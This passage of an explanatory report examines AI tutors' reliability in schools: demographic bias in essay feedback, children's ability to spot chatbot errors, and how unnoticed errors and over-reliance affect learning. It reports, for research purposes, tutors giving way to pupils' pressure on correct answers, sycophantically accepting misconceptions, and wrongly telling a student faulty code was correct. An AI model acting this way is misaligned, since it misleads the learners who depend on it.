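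Their experiment also lacked a comparison in which the student only asked for another explanation, so it is unclear how much of the 14% was due to the pressure. It did not involve real pupils or measure what they learned, and both models are now about a year old. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, where both researchers work, treats the result as a warning and advises schools to test tutors for this weakness before using them in class.

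### When the prompt describes the pupil

The same method can reveal social prejudice, as distinct from cognitive bias. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models, all released before 2025, for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, and submitted each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the writer.

The same essays received more praise and less constructive criticism when the prompt described the writer as Black, Hispanic or Asian rather than white. Feedback for "Hispanic" pupils focused on correct English, while feedback for "white" pupils focused on evidence and argument. Describing the writer as an English language learner raised the share of words typical of that group's feedback, such as "spelling" and "grammar", from 4.9% to 8.7%.

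Some changes of this kind are fair. The prompt asked for feedback that met the student's needs, and a pupil learning English may need help with grammar, though this should not replace comments on the argument. A pupil's race, however, is not a reason to change the feedback. The researchers measured the wording of feedback, not marks or later progress. The effects were smaller and less consistent when they gave only a name associated with a group.

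Some newer models do better. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) described the writers of another 600 essays as John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school. The feedback changed for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not detectably for Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The researchers measured differences in meaning with software, which might have picked up harmless ones, such as a reply addressing John by name. But they also read samples and found that the feedback offered choices more often to boys and gave instructions more often to girls.

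Removing the description may not be enough, because all six models in the same study changed their feedback when the researchers replaced male words in the essays with female ones, although the reverse swap had no clear effect. Marks may be affected too. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* cites evidence that machine scores vary with gender, race and first language, which models can infer from the writing.

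### Whether teachers are any fairer

Teachers have many of the same biases. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, overpraise minority pupils and hold back criticism, and that some expect less of pupils with learning disabilities. Models learn from text that people wrote, so it is unsurprising that they share these biases. Human marks can also be unreliable without being prejudiced. In the physics study, individual human markers ranked the essays so inconsistently that the models' failure to match them is weak evidence of how well the models mark. A school should therefore compare a model with the teacher who would otherwise do the marking, not with a perfect marker.

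Comparisons between people and models give no simple answer. In the gambling experiment by Ge and colleagues, people were steadier than conversational models and closer to the reasoning models. Chandramouli and Gernand found a 19-point framing gap among students who had read at most one card, smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards. However, the students always saw the gain questions first, and the loss questions covered different topics, so the students' gap is not directly comparable with the models' gaps. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on moral decisions in which framing shifted models' responses by 45% and people's by 5%. All three experiments tested choices, which may be a poor guide to how fairly teachers and models mark essays.

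A biased model could affect pupils differently from an equally biased teacher. A pupil has many teachers, whose biases may partly cancel out, whereas a school that used one model for every subject would repeat the same bias each time. However, a model is much easier to test. Before buying one, a school can submit the same essay fifty times under different names, while a teacher could not mark it afresh each time. The school can also keep names and past marks out of the prompt, as exam boards hide candidates' names from human markers.

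## Whether children and students notice the errors

Children judge people by their past accuracy long before they can read. A child who has heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly will usually learn a new word from the accurate adult. Psychologists call this selective trust. It could protect a pupil from an unreliable chatbot if the pupil can tell when the chatbot has been wrong.

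Young children also use past accuracy to decide whether to trust a machine. *Robots vs. humans* (2023), a news report on research with 3- to 5-year-olds, says that they did this with both people and robots. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, tested 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged about four on average. Each child dealt with a voice assistant, a robot or a person that had been either accurate or inaccurate. The children believed the accurate devices and doubted the inaccurate ones, but they kept trusting people who had been wrong.

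### Losing trust after a mistake

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tested how trust changes once errors begin. In the study, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word game. For each of eight unfamiliar objects, a partner on video, either a small robot or a young woman, suggested one of three made-up names, and the player then chose a name. The partner's first four suggestions were right and the last four were wrong. A bell or a buzzer marked each result.

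About 61% of the children followed the partner's first suggestion, when they knew nothing about the partner. Choosing at random would have matched the suggestion a third of the time. Most children also forgave one mistake. By the last object, after three wrong suggestions, only 11% to 25% of the children in each group still followed the partner, compared with 32% to 46% of the adults.

The 6- and 7-year-olds lost more trust than the adults. The share of suggestions they followed fell by 45 percentage points between the accurate and inaccurate parts of the game, compared with 33 for adults. The 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ clearly from either group on this measure. Children lost trust in a mistaken person at about the same rate as in a mistaken robot.

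Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have just started formal schooling treat a word game as serious learning, while adults know from experience that few sources are always wrong. The errors in this game never stopped, so the sceptical children did better. With a tutor that errs once in a hundred messages, a child who gave up on it after the first mistake would lose a lot of good help.

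However, when a robot and a person gave the same apology, the older children followed the robot more often. Chatbots apologise readily, sometimes for corrections that were right, so an apology may restore children's trust even when the next answer is no more reliable.

In the game, a buzzer alerted every player when the partner was wrong, so the game measured how people respond to errors they know about. A homework chatbot gives no such signal. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate flaws. Those who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did, and missing steps were the hardest flaws to spot. Selective trust therefore gives little protection against errors that nobody points out.

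### A robot that gets its maths wrong

In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong* (2023), Helal, Holthaus and colleagues asked 77 pupils at an English primary school to judge GPT-3.5's answers before anyone revealed which were right. The pupils were in Years 3 to 5, aged roughly 7 to 11. A humanoid robot called Pepper read out the model's answers to 29 questions from the Year 3 maths curriculum.

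Thirteen of the 29 answers were faulty: eight had a wrong answer and a wrong explanation, four had the right answer with a wrong explanation, and one gave only some of the possible answers. Each session used 20 questions in random order, ten with good answers and ten with faulty ones. Pupils first wrote down their own answer. Pepper then gave its answer and explanation, and the pupils rated it on a row of five faces. If Pepper had been wrong, it apologised and read out the correct answer, and a researcher discussed the question with the class.

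The pupils identified 72% of the wrong answers, and 81% when they had solved the question themselves. The counts behind these figures, given in the paper's charts, also show how often pupils rejected correct answers.

| Pepper's answer | Rated wrong by pupils who had solved the question | Rated wrong by pupils who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 176 of 217 (81%) | 156 of 243 (64%) |
| Partly correct | 32 of 177 (18%) | 71 of 120 (59%) |
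| Correct | 22 of 533 (4%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

Pupils who had solved the question could tell Pepper's right answers from its wrong ones very well. Pupils who had not solved it rejected 64% of the wrong answers, but also 44% of the right ones. Many were probably just comparing Pepper's answer with their own. A child who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 will reject both 58 and the correct answer, 56.

The partly correct answers are presumably the five in which only the explanation or part of the answer was wrong. Knowing the right answer seems to have made these errors harder to notice. Pupils who had solved the question rated 62% of these answers as right and only 18% as wrong. Most of them would accept an answer that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. If partly correct answers count as errors, the share of errors the pupils caught falls from 72% to 57%.

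Helal and colleagues conclude that most pupils could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is fair for the conditions they tested, but those conditions helped the pupils. Pupils had to commit to their own answer before hearing the robot Pepper's, then say whether Pepper was right. Half of what Pepper told them was faulty, and they learned this as the session went on, so they had reason to doubt it. The questions came from the Year 3 curriculum, which two of the three year groups had already finished.

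A tutor in real use differs on most of these points. Eedi's tutor starts only after a pupil has got a question wrong, so its pupils are more like those in the right-hand column. If such a tutor gave 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, then at the rates in that column pupils would reject 6 of the wrong answers and about 430 of the 990 right ones. Real pupils would probably come to believe a tutor that was nearly always right, so they would reject far fewer of its right answers but also miss more of its wrong ones.

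The statistics also need some caution because the paper's tests treat all 1,540 ratings as independent, although they came from only 77 children. A child who distrusts robots, for example, may bring that distrust to all twenty of their ratings. If any two ratings from the same child had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would carry about as much information as 530 independent ratings (1,540 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1)). The children also sat together and could have influenced one another.

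The main contrasts in the table are large enough to hold despite this, but the smaller gender difference that the paper reports in spotting errors may not be. By the paper's own counts, girls and boys rejected wrong answers almost equally often (72% and 73%), but boys rejected correct answers more than twice as often as girls (22% against 10%). A few boys who rejected every answer could have produced that gap. School year made no clear difference.

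### What makes a chatbot seem trustworthy

Children using a chatbot at home have no rating sheet to remind them to judge its answers. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, retell a case that a teacher described to the New York Times. American eighth-graders researching prophets for a lesson on the novel *Persepolis* wrote down a claim from an AI-assisted search that Moses "got chocolate stains out of T-shirts".

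Children are better at noticing errors when they know the subject, as with Pepper. In earlier research that Dangol and colleagues cite, children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes about them. Children who knew less about a subject could be persuaded by how an answer was presented. Some believed a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps shown looked logical.

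Some children test a chatbot before relying on it. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) let 63 pupils (first grade and grades 6 to 8) question a chatbot about dinosaurs, astronomy or shoes for up to ten minutes. Most trusted it and called it smart or knowledgeable. A few asked questions they could already answer, such as how big a T. rex was, and trusted the chatbot more once it got them right.

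Testing a chatbot this way is a sensible use of selective trust, but it works badly on language models. Children can only test it with questions they can already answer, and these tend to be about common facts that a model also gets right. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the model is right about obscure facts. The child can also be wrong. One girl asked which dinosaur could fly and then asked about pterodactyls, which were not dinosaurs. If the chatbot had named the pterodactyl, she might have accepted that wrong answer as correct.

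Children's trust in chatbots varies with the subject. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project at the University of Michigan, children choosing whom to ask about their health preferred a doctor to a chatbot 98% of the time, but preferred an ordinary grown-up to a chatbot only 60% of the time.

Children may also mean something different by "trustworthy". For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 pupils, from second grade to high school, built chatbots. Middle schoolers made 34 chatbots for hobbies and fun, and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil considered such a chatbot trustworthy because it did what its maker intended. Asking children of this age in a survey whether they trust a chatbot may therefore reveal little about whether they think its answers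 are true.

The pupils also set how confident their chatbots sounded, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average setting was 2.7 for elementary school pupils, 2.6 for middle schoolers and 2.3 for high schoolers. High schoolers more often made chatbots that disclosed their limits. Age may not explain the whole difference, because the age groups attended different programmes and the high schoolers made only 17 chatbots.

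### How older students look for errors

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025 how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% described some kind of checking. The rest described an impression, such as that the answer seemed illogical, was too long or too general, or came without sources.

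Learners who judge an answer by impression can catch nonsense, but the errors most likely to mislead them are those that look normal. Checking whether an answer cites sources is also unreliable, because a model can invent a reference. Two students said they could not identify hallucinations.

Of the comments about checking, 70% mentioned using another source, such as lecture slides, or running the code. The other 30% mentioned repeating the question to the same model or asking it how confident it was. Repeating a question can expose a guess, but not an error that the model makes every time.

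These are also students' own accounts of what they do, which can differ from what they do in practice. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students rejected most wrong solutions when judging them was their only task. But Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes research in which learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error.

A student can notice a conflict between a chatbot's answer and an exercise and still resolve it the wrong way. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an exercise that asked students to repair faulty code. GPT-3.5 failed several times to help one student, then responded that the original code was correct. The student had to decide whether the chatbot or the exercise was wrong, and a beginner could easily have blamed the exercise.

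### Practice at spotting errors

If pupils miss errors because they rarely see one exposed, teachers could expose some on purpose. Dangol and colleagues did this with a game for 21 children aged 6 to 11. The children worked out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares, applied it to a new grid, and then watched GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attempt the same puzzle. They expected it to succeed, and one explained that "AI kind of knows everything". When it coloured the grid wrongly, they burst out laughing. Even children who could not yet read fluently saw the mistake.

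In a second session, the children typed hints for the model and found that it often followed only part of a hint. One group asked for alternating colours on a white background and got something close to the alternating pattern, but without the white background. They had to say exactly what was wrong to write the next hint, which is good practice for checking any answer.

However, the children could see the errors because they had already solved the puzzle and could compare two pictures at a glance. A pupil reading an explanation of fractions has neither advantage. The study used puzzles that children find easy and models found hard, whereas pupils usually ask for help with problems that they find hard and models find easy. The children may have learned that AI makes mistakes, but they may also have learned to expect those mistakes to look silly. The study had no comparison group and did not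 test whether the children got better at finding errors in text.

Ozturk and colleagues' workshops used hidden errors, which are closer to the real problem. The software replaced some replies with fluent but false ones when a second model judged a pupil's design for the chatbot to be vague or inconsistent, and stopped once the design improved. After the workshops, the middle and high school pupils rated their own awareness of hallucination higher. However, linking the errors to poor instructions may have led pupils to conclude that a well-written prompt prevents hallucination. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's engineering students already blamed hallucinations on unclear prompts.

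*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes a coding tutor with a mode in which the student gives instructions and the software deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to find. Because the teacher knows where each planted error is, they can count how many the class catches. The teacher would also need to include plenty of correct work and count false alarms, because otherwise a student who objected to everything would get full marks. At the end, the teacher would have to reveal every error so that students don't go on believing the ones they missed.

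### Knowing that models err

*I would have completely trusted the LLM's response* (Li, Liu and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether a lesson on hallucination changes what students do. The two-and-a-half-hour lesson explained why models lack recent facts, invent references and flatter users, and it taught students to verify answers elsewhere. Nineteen American high school students did two tasks before the lesson and similar ones after it. They answered true-or-false and other short questions about current events, and found ten links to support one side of a debate.

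| Students, out of 19 | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Could describe why models invent references | 3 | 18 |
| Accepted a model's answer about current events without checking | 9 | 1 |
| Handed in at least one source that did not exist | 7 | 4 |

All 19 students had agreed before the lesson that models can produce false information, but nine still accepted answers without checking them, so surveys of awareness are a poor guide to behaviour. Students also submitted invented references even when they understood why models produce them. Of the four who did so after the lesson, three had also done so before it. Four students improved and one got worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

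The researchers offer two explanations for the difference between the tasks. Typing a question about a concert tour into a search engine takes no more effort than asking a chatbot, while opening ten links is tedious. The students had also seen the correct answers to the first set of news questions, but nobody had told them which of their links were broken. The feedback on the news questions served the same purpose as Flanagan's buzzer, and one student who switched to a search engine wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me."

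The improvement on news questions may be partly due to the shorter second test. Students answered four questions before the lesson and only two after it, which made a perfect score easier to get. A student with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get four out of four 41% of the time, but two out of two 64% of the time. The study also had no comparison group, the students had chosen a summer course on AI, and nobody tested them again weeks later.

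Where the lesson worked, students learned to look up a certain kind of claim whether or not it seemed suspicious, rather than to recognise false sentences. Routinely looking claims up is the better defence against hallucinations that read just like the truth. It helps much less with reasoning errors such as the crossed-out sixes, where the answer is correct but the reasoning is wrong.

Schools may struggle to find even this much time. New York's compulsory modules cover all AI topics in 90 minutes a year. Using a chatbot to teach students to spot errors may not work either. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but gave them no lasting skill in recognising it.

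### Changing how the chatbot writes

A company could make its chatbot's errors easier to notice instead of training the pupil. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two such changes with people learning a science or technology subject. Shorter replies helped them detect errors involving a logical fallacy, perhaps because a bad step is easier to see in less text, but did not lead them to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning.

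*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that changing the length of a reply did not by itself reliably improve people's accuracy. People did well when the model's explanation was correct, but often repeated the error when it was not. This can be consistent with the improvement that Li, Song and colleagues found, because theirs was for one kind of error.

A chatbot that hedges every reply gives pupils no clue about which answers to doubt. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a chatbot that gives 1,000 replies, 50 of them wrong. Pupils accept 90% of its replies if it never hedges and 70% if it always does. In the last row, it hedges on only 100 replies, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones, and pupils accept half of the hedged replies and 90% of the others.

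| The chatbot hedges on | Wrong replies accepted | Right replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 of 50 | 855 of 950 |
| Everything | 35 of 50 | 665 of 950 |
| 100 replies, including 40 wrong ones | 29 of 50 | 831 of 950 |

Hedging on everything prevents ten errors but loses 190 good answers. Selective hedging prevents more errors and loses fewer good answers, but only if the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well.

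People do respond to such cues. UC Irvine (2025) reported research led by Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated how accurate models were, but judged accuracy better when the replies included words of uncertainty. The high school students in the hallucination lesson behaved similarly. Before the lesson, they checked only 3 of 16 answers that the model stated without qualification, but 6 of 10 that mentioned its limits or advised checking. The numbers are very small, and the wording was not randomly assigned.

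Younger pupils may be the least likely to like a tutor that says it is unsure. No elementary pupil in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops chose the lowest confidence setting, which begins an answer with "I'm not sure, but".

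## What unnoticed errors do to learning

The last term of the formula, h, is the share of unnoticed errors that leave a lasting false belief. Nobody has measured it for children who use chatbots. The two closest experiments, both published in 2025, seem to disagree. In one, errors roughly halved learners' scores, while in the other, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than learners who got no feedback.

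### Two experiments with controlled errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics on a site resembling an online course. Their 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. The researchers programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics. Participants could check its replies in an online textbook or a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting errors.

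Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. According to Stevens News, participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered participants' confidence in their own ability.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an unnoticed error lowered scores. Suppose that only the 15% who reported an error noticed it, and that noticing protected them completely, so they scored about 63%. The other 85% must then have scored about 21% to bring the average down to 27.5%. On these assumptions, an unnoticed error lowered the chance of a right answer by about 42 percentage points. This is an immediate effect, because participants solved the problems with the chatbot still available. Some may have used a false statement once and then forgotten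 it.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners on a maths platform to four groups. One group received no feedback. The other three received feedback from a language model that was always accurate, faulty half the time or always faulty. The groups with always accurate and always faulty feedback both gained significantly more than the group with none. The study reported no such advantage for the group whose feedback was faulty half the time.

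| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 177 college students and other adults | 252 learners, ages not stated |
| Subject | Introductory statistics | Twelve maths problems on three learning objectives |
| Errors | Factual errors written by the researchers | Errors in a model's feedback |
| Main comparison | The same chatbot without errors | No feedback |
| Test | Practice problems during the session | Two questions per lesson, identical before and after |

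Steinbach and colleagues give contradictory accounts of whether learners found the faulty feedback useful, so neither is safe to rely on. They write in one sentence of their extended abstract that the group whose feedback was always wrong rated it more useful than the other two groups rated theirs, but in another that usefulness fell as errors increased.

### How both results can hold

Li and colleagues compared faulty help with accurate help, while the striking result from Steinbach and colleagues comes from comparing faulty help with no help. A faulty hint could be worse than an accurate one and still better than none if it made the learner look at the problem again.

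Steinbach and colleagues did not report smaller gains from faulty feedback than from accurate feedback. But if their groups were equal in size, each had 63 people, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Half a standard deviation would be a large effect for a few lessons, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller harm.

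The errors were also easier to notice in the maths experiment. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who already knew more maths were better at spotting faulty feedback. Feedback that is wrong every time is easy to recognise, as was the unreliable partner in Flanagan and colleagues' word game after a few bad suggestions. Steinbach and colleagues think noticing the errors led learners to spend longer on the feedback and think harder. The group whose feedback was always wrong did spend more time and report more confusion than the group without feedback.

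Unlike the group whose feedback was always wrong, the group that met errors half the time did not benefit, which suggests that errors don't generally help by making people think. Learners in the second group had a harder task because they had to work out which messages to believe. Their situation was also closer to that of a pupil with a real tutor, though real tutors make errors less often. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in about 7% of 2,389 feedback messages that GPT-4 wrote for statistics students. The result for feedback that is always wrong is therefore weak evidence about the effect of an occasional error from a tutor the pupil trusts.

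The kind of error also matters. If a tutor says that the median is the most common value in a list, a pupil who believes this will get most median questions wrong. If the tutor explains the median correctly but miscounts one list, the mistake affects only that problem, and the pupil can still learn the right method. The factual errors in the statistics experiment seem closer to the first kind. Steinbach and colleagues did not separate the two kinds and recommend that future studies do so.

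Some errors are hard for students to notice because they are what students want to hear. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, which found that telling students a wrong answer was right was particularly harmful because they had more trouble detecting this kind of error. A sycophantic tutor makes this error when it accepts a pupil's misconception.

Using the same questions before and after a lesson makes the maths gains harder to interpret. The repetition can't by itself explain why two groups gained more than the group without feedback, since all four groups saw the questions twice. But a learner puzzled by bad feedback might keep thinking about a question they remembered and work out its answer without learning a method that would solve a new question. With only two questions per lesson, one lucky guess can raise a learner's score for that lesson from 0% to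 50%.

Extra time could have produced some of the gain. Testing whether the errors themselves added anything would have required a group that spent just as long on accurate feedback. In a school trial described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, pupils who combined an AI tutor with practice to mastery spent more time per question than the other groups and were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. However, their tutor was designed to help them rather than mislead them.

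A newer experiment suggests another reason why faulty explanations might do little damage. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), explaining the correct answer did not reliably teach people more than just showing it, even though they rated the explanations as more effective. A tutor that guided people through correcting their own mistakes worked better, helping them resolve 64% of their errors. If reading a good explanation adds little, a bad one may do little harm as long as learners can still find the right answer.

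The two experiments gave different results on prior knowledge. In statistics, scores fell further among people who knew less. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which gives a beginner little protection. Women's scores fell further than men's, and people who were new to chatbots or were not native English speakers reported fewer errors. In maths, prior knowledge affected how accurate learners thought the feedback was, but not how much they gained. However, the pre-test measured prior knowledge with only two questions per lesson.

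Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, suggests introducing chatbots only after students know the basics of a concept. A ten-year-old starting fractions is closer to the beginners in that study than to a learner who can tell that every piece of feedback is wrong.

### Repetition, correction and confidence

Neither experiment followed a false belief over time. Psychologists have tracked false beliefs about trivia, news and general knowledge, mostly in adults, and their findings suggest when a false belief learned from a chatbot might last.

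People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first read a set of statements. They rated repeated statements as truer than new ones every time, with overall averages of 4.52 and 4.14. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and truth ratings rose with the number of repetitions.

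Children show the effect too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* cites studies that found it in people aged 5 to 80. *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection* compared 11- to 14-year-olds with adults on news headlines and found no significant difference in the size of the effect.

A pupil can easily see a chatbot's error more than once, because models often repeat a wrong answer when asked again, and a child who copies the story of Fractus into their notes will reread it before a test. However, a gap of 0.38 points between average ratings is a small shift in belief. These experiments also mostly use statements that people cannot judge from what they know, so the results apply better to a story about an invented Roman than to a fractions method that a pupil could test on 12/24.

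A correction usually reduces people's reliance on a false claim, but often not to the level of people who never read it. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a fictional warehouse fire, then read that this was wrong. When asked what could have caused explosions during the fire, they still tend to mention the liquids, even though they remember the details of the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes this as the continued influence effect. Researchers have also found it with false beliefs about education.

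This counts against safeguards that act after the pupil has read the message, such as Eedi's plan to alert a moderator when a conversation goes wrong. A quick correction is much better than none, but stopping the message before the pupil sees it would probably be better. The same concern applies to teachers who plant errors for a class to find. It is uncertain how far this concern applies to school maths, because a pupil who learns why crossing out the sixes fails also gets a method that works, while a reader of the fire story may be left with no explanation for the fire.

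Metcalfe and Eich (2019) describe the hypercorrection effect, in which people who are shown the right answer are more likely to remember it if they had been confident in their wrong one. A pupil who is sure that 1/8 is bigger than 1/4 may therefore learn well from being corrected. But an unnoticed error stays uncorrected unless a teacher or a later lesson happens to address it.

The feedback also has to be true. In an experiment in the same paper, *Memory and truth*, some people who had made a mistake were given another wrong answer as feedback. The more confident they had been in their original mistake, the more likely they were to give the new wrong answer later. The correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.26 when the feedback was true (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With about two dozen people in each comparison, this difference means little. But the experiment gives no sign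 that only true feedback can replace confident mistakes, so a tutor's wrong feedback could replace a pupil's misconception with a new one.

A corrected error can also return over time. Butler, Fazio and Marsh tested people on science questions either immediately or a week after showing them the right answers. Their finding is the paper's title, *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011). Structural Learning's *The Hypercorrection Effect* explains that an old error can come back if the person forgets the correct answer. A teacher who finds that a chatbot has misled a pupil should therefore go over the correct answer again in a later lesson.

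Structural Learning also cites work by Metcalfe and Finn as evidence of hypercorrection in children. Children may still find correction harder than adults do. In *Don't make the same mistake twice*, Loehr (2018) studied how preadolescents learned mathematical definitions. Adults correct errors better when they remember making them, and Loehr notes that children probably remember their past errors less well.

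### What nobody has measured

Research still lacks a study that exposes children to rare, hard-to-spot errors and tests their learning weeks or months later. Li (2025) studied only adult learners in *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, a dissertation on faulty AI-generated feedback and chatbot replies. The Eedi trial measured children's learning, but its tutors removed the errors they found.

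Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied a setting closer to an ordinary classroom, in which 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo practised equations with Maddox, a cartoon fox. Some pupils saw a warning that Maddox could make mistakes, while the others saw only an instruction to read Maddox's messages carefully. The warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many errors.

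Maddox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no mistakes, so the study could not show whether a warning helps pupils catch mistakes. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, and the researchers did not report learning results. Asking the same tutor for another hint is also a poor way to check the first one.

Nagashima and colleagues also point to research in which students who worked on incorrect examples understood the ideas better than students who saw only correct ones, though the first group knew there were errors to correct.

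Planting subtle errors in children's lessons and leaving them uncorrected for months would be hard to justify, but a tutoring company could learn much the same from errors that occur anyway. Subject experts would have to search its stored conversations for them, since relying on pupils' complaints would miss the errors pupils didn't notice. The company could then find similar pupils who received a correct reply to the same question, and compare both groups on a new question weeks later. At Christodoulou's estimate of 12 errors per pupil a year, 1,000 pupils would meet about 12,000. The company should correct the misled pupils after the test.

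### Whether right answers do more harm than wrong ones

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students in autumn 2023. The trial is the strongest evidence for Støre and Samuels's fear that AI will spare children from thinking. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

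The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The first practised with only their books and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. The third had their books and notes plus GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the teachers' solutions and instructed to give hints instead of answers. The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

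| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. Its users most often just asked for the answer, and they did not think they had learned less. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged, although its users believed they had done better.

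But GPT Base was often wrong, so the trial did not test reliance on correct answers. When the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time. It used a faulty method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic error in 8%. GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so comparing it with GPT Base cannot show which difference protected students.

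In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tried to separate the explanations. If faulty methods had misled students, they should have done worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base most often got wrong. Faulty methods sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students were mainly copying answers, using the chatbot as a "crutch".

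Their estimates suggest that errors may explain more of the harm than that conclusion implies. Combined with the average error rates, the estimates put the exam loss from using GPT Base at all at about 3.5 points, with another 1.2 from faulty methods and 0.8 from arithmetic slips. Errors would then account for roughly a third of the harm. None of the three figures is precise, and plausible values for faulty methods range from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.

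Students who had used GPT Tutor also did somewhat worse in the exam on the problems GPT Base often got wrong, even though GPT Tutor rarely made those errors. GPT Base's error rate may therefore partly reflect how hard a problem was. The crutch explanation is still more likely, because students so often asked for only the answer, but the trial does not rule out harm from errors.

Later research suggests that the harm depends on how students use the tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those students scored higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. By contrast, *The Effects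 of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. This was the university trial of 2,379 undergraduates that Barshay reported.

The statistics experiment and the Turkish trial allow a rough comparison between the harm from errors and the harm from over-reliance. Errors lowered learners' scores by about 35 points on the problems they affected, while unrestricted use of GPT Base lowered students' scores by about 5 points across the whole exam. Errors would therefore have to affect about 15% of a pupil's problems to lower the overall score as much. A leading model now makes mistakes on a far smaller share of ordinary school maths problems, so over-reliance is probably the greater danger for a pupil who uses one to get homework answers.

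The comparison mixes different learners and tests, and some of the Turkish loss may have come from errors. It also counts each error only once, although a pupil who picks up an invalid method may keep using it without the chatbot.

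## Expert review before and during lessons

Pupils often miss a model's errors, and a later correction may not fully undo a false belief. A reviewer can avoid both problems by catching an error before the lesson or before the message is sent. In the formula, r is the share of errors that reviewers catch before delivery. None of the projects described here measured r, but their different review procedures show which errors each kind of check is likely to catch.

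### Advance review of GPT-3's cues

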